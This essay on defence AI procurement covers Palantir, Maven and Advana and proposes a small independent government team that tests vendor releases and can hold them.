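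Britain moved closer to Palantir in September 2025, when John Healey, then defence secretary, signed a £1.5 billion investment deal with the company, according to Morning Star's *MPs raise concerns over Palantir*. After the Swiss revelations that December, members of Parliament called for tougher checks on Palantir's government contracts (Abdullahi, 2025, *UK Government Urged to Review Palantir Contracts After Swiss Security Report*). The Ministry of Defence does not appear to have published an assessment of the company's software that outsiders could compare with the Swiss one. Its experts may have reached a different conclusion for good reasons, since Britain already shares far more intelligence with the United States than Switzerland does.

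NATO's quick purchase of Maven, without competition, comes closest to a case in which the buyer took on a requirement and a product at the same time. Sharing a platform with the Americans makes it easier to fight alongside them, which may justify the choice. But each purchase made for this reason strengthens the case for the next, however well or badly the software performs.

### Public control and its critics

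Toh and Mullins want the government to take back part of what it has outsourced. In the Second World War, they write, American planners dictated the terms on which industry produced weapons. By the end of the 1970s the government was handing more technology development to companies, and the shift sped up in the 1980s and 1990s. Officials expected competition to make innovation faster and cheaper, but the industry shrank to a few dominant firms and costs did not fall. They see AI as the latest and perhaps most consequential example of this outsourcing.

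Toh and Mullins propose that the government rebuild its capacity to develop, maintain and oversee key parts of its AI infrastructure, especially the data systems from which models learn. This stops short of nationalising the industry, and the government would keep buying commercial technology where that saves money. They accept that rebuilding this capacity would bring inefficiencies and upfront costs, which they consider necessary for expertise and human control over the use of force.

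The usual reply is that governments build software slowly and badly. Blank (2025), in *The Department of War Just Shot the Accountants and Opted for Speed*, says that under the old American system, writing the requirements could take a year or more. In that time, a commercial product may have gone through several versions.

Both sides can cite Advana, a data platform that the Pentagon directed itself and hired the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton to expand and maintain for up to $674 million. It began in 2021 as an accounting tool, and had about 20,000 users within months and more than 72,000 by 2023. It helped American troops to track supplies for Ukraine. But the platform began to struggle, and in June 2024 the AI office stopped development to strengthen the underlying design. A month later the office announced a plan for a $15 billion contract to bring in more companies, which the department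 put on hold in July 2025. Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) calls Advana a "victim of its own success" and reports the later explanation of Andrew Mapes, the office's deputy chief, that it had accumulated many tools that did not serve the whole department. The office has since split it into three programmes.

Advana's trouble began before the 2025 cuts, as the critics of public software say. Toh and Mullins could answer that the cuts then removed the people who were supposed to repair it. "Literally, there's no one else to do it," an official told Defense One. Buying a finished product would not have solved this, because staff still have to find the department's data, understand it and check the security of each new source, which can take months. Advana is also a poor test of public development, since a contractor did much of the work.

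The argument is easier to settle if an army separates building a platform from questioning one. A vendor will probably be better at building something like Maven, which takes hundreds of engineers and years of work. The army needs far fewer people to question it, provided that the army owns its test cases, its logs and a usable copy of its data. Toh and Mullins are therefore most persuasive about data. Their case for developing more of the technology in-house is weaker for models, where private companies invest sums that no defence ministry could match.

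The Army already has some of this capacity in its own software centre. Programme managers can turn to it when they "run into a wall" with a manufacturer, according to Vance Snell, a computer scientist quoted in the U.S. Army's *Army Software & Innovation Center enables Army Continuous Transformation*. Snell works at the centre, however, and the account does not include a count of the problems solved. The centre also could not repair code that the Army has no right to alter.

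### The smallest useful team

For one platform, nine people could be enough. Their job would be to understand the design well enough to argue with the vendor about it. The test organisation would still run the large trials.

| Role | People | A question they must answer without the vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Data engineer | 2 | Can we rebuild yesterday's map from our own copy of the data? |
| Model tester | 2 | On which of our cases is the new version worse? |
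| Security engineer | 2 | Who and what can reach the target list? |
| Experienced user, such as a targeting officer | 2 | Would a tired crew misread this screen? |
| Head of team | 1 | Should this release wait? |

The team needs two people for each specialism because people leave. If each post is empty 20% of the time, a team with one person for each of the four specialisms covers all four only 41% of the time, while a team with two for each covers them 85% of the time. At the 70% vacancy rate that GAO found in the Responsible AI posts, even the paired team would cover all four only 7% of the time. Filling the posts therefore matters more than authorising them. The engineers should be civilians who expect to stay for at least five years. The two experienced users should rotate so that they know current practice, but they should never both change in the same year.

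Nine people working 220 days a year would cost about $3 million at $1,500 a day each, the rate used in the example of switching suppliers. That is 0.2% of the $1.5 billion request for Maven. Good engineers may cost more, and the team will need computers and secure offices, but even three times the cost would be only 0.6% of the request.

The team needs a frozen copy of each version, the logs, the private test cases and a regular export of the data in a form that other software can open. It should be able to read the source code at the vendor's office and question the engineers who wrote it without going through a sales manager. It also needs to talk to users directly, because a colonel whose staff distrust the map may mention it to a visiting engineer long before anyone files a report.

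Access is of little use if the team can only advise. No new version should reach the troops until the team's head has signed it off. The head should report to someone outside the programme office, and the programme's managers should have no say in the head's promotion.

A team with the power to hold a release may become too cautious, which is also a risk of DOT&E's independence. A hold should therefore last at most ten days unless the team has found a specific fault. A senior commander should be able to overrule it immediately by stating the reason and the known risk in writing. The power should cover only new releases, not the version in use, and urgent security repairs should keep their own faster route.

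A vendor's hundreds of engineers will know the product better than the team's nine officials and will probably be right in most disagreements about code, so vendors might object to being second-guessed. But the team knows what the army is trying to do and loses nothing by reporting bad news. It should have to explain each hold to the vendor and correct its own mistakes in writing, which would also teach it the design.

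A team like this can become a formality. GAO found that the Pentagon's Responsible AI Working Council held no meetings between late 2024 and August 2025, which officials blamed on other priorities. Four parts of the department told GAO that they had problems during the gap that collaboration would have helped solve. The council has met again since but still has no charter setting out its responsibilities, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). The department has accepted GAO's recommendations on the council and the staffing.

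Earlier signs are easier to miss. The team's reports may start to reuse the vendor's charts. The team may learn of an update from users, or sign off within an hour of receiving 300 changed files. Its members may need to call the vendor to answer any of the questions in the table. Commanders may overrule the team without giving reasons, and posts may stay vacant for months with no effect on the release schedule.

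If a team never stops a release, the software may be good or the team may be missing flaws. The army can find out which by asking the vendor, or another group of engineers, to hide three realistic flaws in practice releases without telling the team when. A team that catches 80% of such flaws would miss all three less than 1% of the time, so if the team misses all three, the army should assume that it is missing real ones as well.
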